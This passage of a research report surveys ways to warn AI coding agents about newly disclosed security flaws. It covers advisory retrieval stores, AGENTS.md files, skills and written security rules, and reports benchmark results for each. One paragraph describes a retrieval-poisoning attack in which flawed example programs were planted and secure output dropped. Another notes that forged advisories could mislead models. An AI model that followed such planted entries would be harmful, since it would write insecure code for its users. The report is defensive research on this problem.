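The results from CodeGuarder, RESCUE and SEEK are estimates of what is possible, because all three used fixed collections of past flaws and didn't measure how long a new advisory takes to reach the model. A system that needs repaired code and a summary of the mistake will also take longer to update than one that needs only a package name and a version number.

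### Missing and untrustworthy entries

Even a store with daily updates can have large gaps. SEEK has fewer fixes than weakness types, and only about 126 of its fixes (13%) are in Python. Lin, Wang and colleagues drew 12,053 pairs of functions from the same dataset, so SEEK's stricter filtering may have removed most of the available material. The filtering avoids misleading examples, but it also drops real flaws with incomplete records.

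A correct entry can also become outdated, as the advice to install Requests 2.32.0 did, so a tool should check the package index as well as the advisory.

Attackers may try to add their own entries. Lin, Wang and colleagues simulated this with a coding tool that retrieves ordinary example programs. For each request, they added the five flawed programs that most resembled it. The share of secure code fell from 60.8% to 50.6%. With CodeGuarder's security advice alongside the examples, it was 66.5%. The attack changed only the examples, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could change the security advice too.

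Ordinary public code can do similar damage without an attacker. In one widely used collection, Lin, Wang and colleagues found 841 pieces of Java code that generated random numbers, and 684 of them used a method too predictable for security.

A model can't always judge from the text alone whether an entry is genuine. DeepSeek, for example, rejected YUL's correct version numbers. Training like ReCode's might make a model accept such messages more readily, but it could also make the model more likely to accept a forged advisory. The tool therefore has to check where an entry came from before the model sees it.

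## Tests of standing instructions and documentation files

Standing instructions don't depend on a retrieval system finding the right advisory, but somebody has to decide in advance which warnings to include.

### The system prompt, the project file and skills

A coding agent receives the programmer's request, the tool's system prompt, and the team's project file, usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. More than 60,000 open-source projects have an AGENTS.md file, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited in The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

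A skill is a package of instructions, documentation and tools on one subject. The agent is told that the skill exists but opens it only when the subject seems relevant. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and other companies soon adopted them.

| Text | Who can change it | When a new warning takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company behind the tool | With the company's next update, for all users |
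| Project file | Anyone who can edit the project | Usually at the start of the next session |
| Skill | The skill's author | Once the user has updated the skill and the agent opens it |

Tools also differ in which project files they read. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex combines every AGENTS.md file from the project's main folder down to the folder it is working in. OpenCode adds a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that folder. A warning in the main folder's file is therefore more likely to be in the context before the agent starts writing than one in a subfolder's file.

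### Vercel's test with Next.js 16

In January 2026, Vercel tested whether agents could use functions that were missing from their training data. The functions came from version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's web framework. One task required a file named `proxy.ts`, which had replaced `middleware.ts`.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four setups. In the last one, AGENTS.md contained an 8 KB documentation index that listed the location of each page, and the agent could open the pages it needed.

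| Setup | Passed every check (%) | Passed the tests of behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53 | 63 |
| Documentation in a skill | 53 | 58 |
| Skill, with an order in AGENTS.md to use it | 79 | 84 |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100 | 100 |

Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. There were probably 19, because every pass rate in its results matches a whole number of tasks out of 19. If so, the index beat the ordered skill by only four tasks, which could be chance. It beat no documentation by nine, which is much harder to explain by chance.

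The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. That isn't a whole number of the 19 tasks, so the figure may count repeated attempts. When explicitly told to use the skill, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time. Unopened skills don't fully explain the lack of improvement. If opening the skill had helped as much as it did after the explicit instruction, a 44% opening rate should have raised the score by about 12 points, or two tasks. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, but the drop from 63% to 58% on the behaviour tests is a difference of only one task.

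The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent to open the skill first, the agent followed the documentation but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. Telling it to explore the project first worked better.

The 100% score was fragile, as a later change to the tool that installs the index shows. The developers added a task that asked only for every request to be logged to the console, which in Next.js 16 requires `proxy.ts`. The task didn't name this new feature, so it comes close to testing unprompted use. According to Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, the agent scored 0% with the index's original instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" and 20 to 40% with a stronger order to read the documentation. It passed all six attempts when the file said "What you remember about Next.js is WRONG for this project."

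### A framework that writes its own instructions

Vercel then built the approach into the framework. Next.js (2026) announced in March that version 16.2 would include the documentation in the installed package, and that new projects would start with an AGENTS.md file pointing to it. In version 16.3, the command that runs a project locally also writes this pointer into AGENTS.md and keeps it up to date, though a project can opt out with one setting. The Next.js team retired its earlier documentation skills at the same time.

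This gives a library's maintainers a direct way to reach coding agents. When a team upgrades Next.js, the documentation changes with it, and nobody has to edit AGENTS.md. But because the documentation always matches the installed version, a project that stays on a vulnerable release keeps documentation written before anyone disclosed the flaw, and the agent gets no warning from it. The Next.js guide to coding agents describes a separate, experimental feature that shows reminders about security upgrades.

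The newest agents no longer need the file for these tasks. The table shows three Claude models from the Next.js scoreboard. Next.js 16 came out in October 2025, between the cutoffs of the first two models.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Passed without AGENTS.md (%) | Passed with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 43 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 82 | 100 |
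| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 100 | 100 |

A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, which inflates every model's score. The scoreboard also counts a task as failed if an older model never ran it. Eight older agents score exactly 75% with the file, so they probably never ran the last quarter of the tasks. If so, Sonnet 4.6 passed 57% of the tasks it ran without the file and all of them with it.

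A later knowledge cutoff is one likely reason for the improvement, but the models differ in other ways too. An agent can also study the installed package. In one trial that the Next.js developers describe, an agent without documentation read the framework's code, worked out what to change and built the project successfully.

### Google's test of a skill

Google tested a skill for its Gemini API, the service through which programs use Google's models. The skill lists the current models and libraries, gives short examples and links to the documentation. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes the test, which consists of 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code. An answer fails if it uses one of Google's old libraries for the API.

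The Gemini API skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 117 prompts from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Two earlier Gemini 3 models started at 6.8% and also did very well with the skill. The older 2.5 models improved much less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

The skill may have worked better here than in Vercel's test because deciding to open it was easier. Every prompt was about the Gemini API, and the model had only two tools, one to open the skill and one to fetch web pages. Vercel's agent was working in a project with many other files to read.

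Users have to update the skill by hand. Schmid and McDonald warn that old copies could eventually do "more harm than good".

Both companies benefit if developers install their documentation, and both tests cover new or deprecated functions rather than vulnerabilities. Google's test doesn't check whether the program works. The results should apply best to security fixes that replace one named function or package with another, such as `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`, and less to a weakness like log injection. It is also easier to recognize that a request for a Next.js page requires the Next.js documentation than that a request to fetch two web pages requires a security advisory.

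### A ban on one package

Supabase, a company that provides databases and login systems, publishes instructions that developers can copy into a Next.js project. Supabase's *AI Prompt* bans a deprecated login package and names its replacement:

```ts
import { createMiddlewareClient } from '@supabase/auth-helpers-nextjs'  // banned
import { createServerClient } from '@supabase/ssr'                      // required
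```

It also includes complete working code and a checklist, and it warns that the old pattern can log users out repeatedly and cause security vulnerabilities. An agent only has to recognise a name, rather than recall a flaw or decide which general principle applies.

Supabase's prompt shows how hard it is to write a precise ban. It forbids the agent to use `get`, `set` or `remove` and tells it to stop if it finds any of them. Yet the code that the prompt requires calls `response.cookies.set`. The ban is evidently meant for three functions in the old way of handling cookies, but the agent has to work that out. Supabase publishes no test results with the prompt, so its effect is unknown.

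### General and specific security rules

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of general and specific wording. It tested three coding agents, all using the 35-billion-weight model Qwen3.6, on Python tasks, each with one type of weakness that the agents tended to introduce. The table shows how often the agents wrote a program that worked but failed its security tests.

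| Guidance added to the request | Working but vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3 |
| All 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a software security organisation | 24.2 |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3 |
| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7 |
| Guidance written for this task | 6.9 |

The improvements from the reminder and the OWASP principles were small enough to be chance. The OWASP principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 tasks, so the agents often had the right rule and didn't apply it. For a web page that redirects its visitors, the difference between a general rule and a restated one might look like this:

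```
Validate all redirects.

If a redirect address comes from the request, allow only
pages on this site. Reject addresses that start with //.
```

The second version specifies when the rule applies and what to check. It also covers `//evil.com`, which looks like a path on the same site but sends the browser to another one. A security team could write a rule like this on the day somebody discloses a weakness. Guidance for a single task works even better, but its author has to know in advance which flaw the agent will introduce.

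The PRECEPT system writes such rules automatically. It runs an agent on hundreds of practice tasks, revises the rules that failed and keeps a revision if new runs show a benefit. With these rules, 97 to 98% of the agents' working programs passed their security tests on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 80 to 82% without them. The system needs practice tasks with security tests, so it would be slow to respond to a new flaw.

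Specific rules can also cause errors when they apply too widely. One PRECEPT rule was to fill in text templates with Python's `str.format`. The agent applied it to HTML templates that use double braces, which turned `Hello, {{name}}!` into `Hello, {Alice}!`. Programs failed their ordinary tests in 72% of the runs in which the agent opened this rule and 33% of the others.

Agents are also poor at writing their own rules. Guo and colleagues showed each agent a failed security test, let it fix the flaw and gave it a similar task in a new session. The agents introduced the same type of flaw 26.7% of the time, almost as often as agents that had never seen the failure. None had saved a note about what they learned without being asked. When the researchers asked for one, the agents wrote it in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of those notes referred to functions or fields from the original task.

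### When a reminder is enough

A short reminder had a much larger effect in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers added one sentence asking for a program that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0 to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3 to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one percentage point.

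Most of these models are probably much larger than the one in the PRECEPT study, and they ran at their highest reasoning setting. They may know more defences that a reminder can prompt them to use. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on deserialization, the group of flaws that includes unsafe YAML loading. They stayed close to zero on flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a program may reveal.

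A reminder can't give a model information about a flaw disclosed after its training. In the PinTrace tests, a similar instruction did little to improve the choice of library versions.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build 100 web applications each, with and without a paragraph of OWASP-based requirements. The requirements cut scanner warnings per application by about a third, mostly because the tools added basic protections such as security headers. High-severity warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

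But the agents also installed about twice as many packages, and high-severity advisories for those packages rose from 198 to 344. The paragraph called for password hashing and secure sessions, and the agents often added login features to applications that had no users. Andročec traced all the advisories that appeared only with the new packages to three of them: `bcrypt`, `connect-sqlite3` and `sqlite3`. Twelve applications used only alternatives such as `bcryptjs` and had no high-severity advisories, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests naming a few packages in the paragraph could prevent most of the added advisories.

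### Rules that agents ignore

Agents usually follow simple instructions in a project file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't, partly because projects whose files mention `uv` are set up to use it. The files raised costs by around 20% without significantly improving the share of tasks solved. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness from general style guides and architecture notes.

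Compliance in real projects is less even. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 commits by agents against the rules in their project files. Agents followed most rules, but they tended to follow a given rule either consistently or never. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of 2,300 project files, of which only 14.5% covered security.

Long files may be less of a problem than long sessions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, but compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. The test used one deliberately trivial instruction, so it doesn't show whether an agent would apply a hundred security rules equally well.

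Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved PRECEPT from short tasks to real projects. About 13% of the agent's working code was secure, with or without the library. Of 30 tasks where the code worked but was insecure, there were 10 in which the agent opened no security document and only four in which it went back to one after its first edit. A typical project task took 108 tool calls, compared with nine for a short task, so most edits came long after the agent had last read a rule.

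About half of those 30 tasks also required knowledge of how the project handled security. The tasks came from a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which had already tested naming the relevant CWE type in the prompt. According to Andročec's summary, that didn't solve the problem either.

Other instructions in the same file can work against a security rule. For example, many teams tell agents to follow the project's existing style. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that this instruction strengthens the influence of nearby code, including insecure code. A general security hint reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

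An outdated rule can be as harmful as a missing one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the file raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Automatic checks work better than written instructions for rules that a program can verify. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns rules from AGENTS.md into such checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

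### How many warnings fit in 8 KB

Vercel's index took up 8 KB, after compression from 40 KB. A short warning about the Requests flaw is 64 bytes long, including the line break:

```
requests | before 2.32.0 | CVE-2024-35195 | use 2.32.2 or later

8,192 bytes / 64 bytes = 128 warnings
```

The CVE catalogue gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, or 110 a day. Together they would take up about 2.5 MB. An 8 KB file could hold 0.3% of them, slightly more than one day's worth. Supabase's prompt, which covers a single package, would fill more than half of that file.

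Most CVEs don't belong in any given project file, because they concern products that the project doesn't use. A team can also combine warnings. One minimum version covers every flaw fixed up to that release:

```
requests>=2.32.2
```

At 17 bytes each, including the line break, 481 lines that each set a library's minimum version fit in 8 KB. The 267 libraries in the PinTrace sample would need about 4.5 KB if all their names were as short as `requests`. The number of lines would depend on how many libraries the project uses rather than on how many flaws researchers disclose. But somebody still has to raise the minimum after each new advisory, and a dependency file is a better place for these minimums because the package manager enforces them there.

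One instruction could replace most of these lines:

```
Add Python packages with `uv add`. Do not write version numbers from memory.
```

The package manager's lookup also covers fixes published after the team wrote the instruction. The instruction doesn't update packages that are already installed, so the team still needs to audit those regularly.

That leaves the 8 KB for things a package manager can't look up, such as unsafe functions, banned packages and rules for new classes of weakness. A rule with its conditions for use takes more space than a version number, and at 200 bytes each, about 40 would fit. A team would have to choose the rules its agents get wrong most often and remove them when newer models no longer need them. Moving the rest into separate documents with an index would save space, but the agent would again have to decide when to open them.
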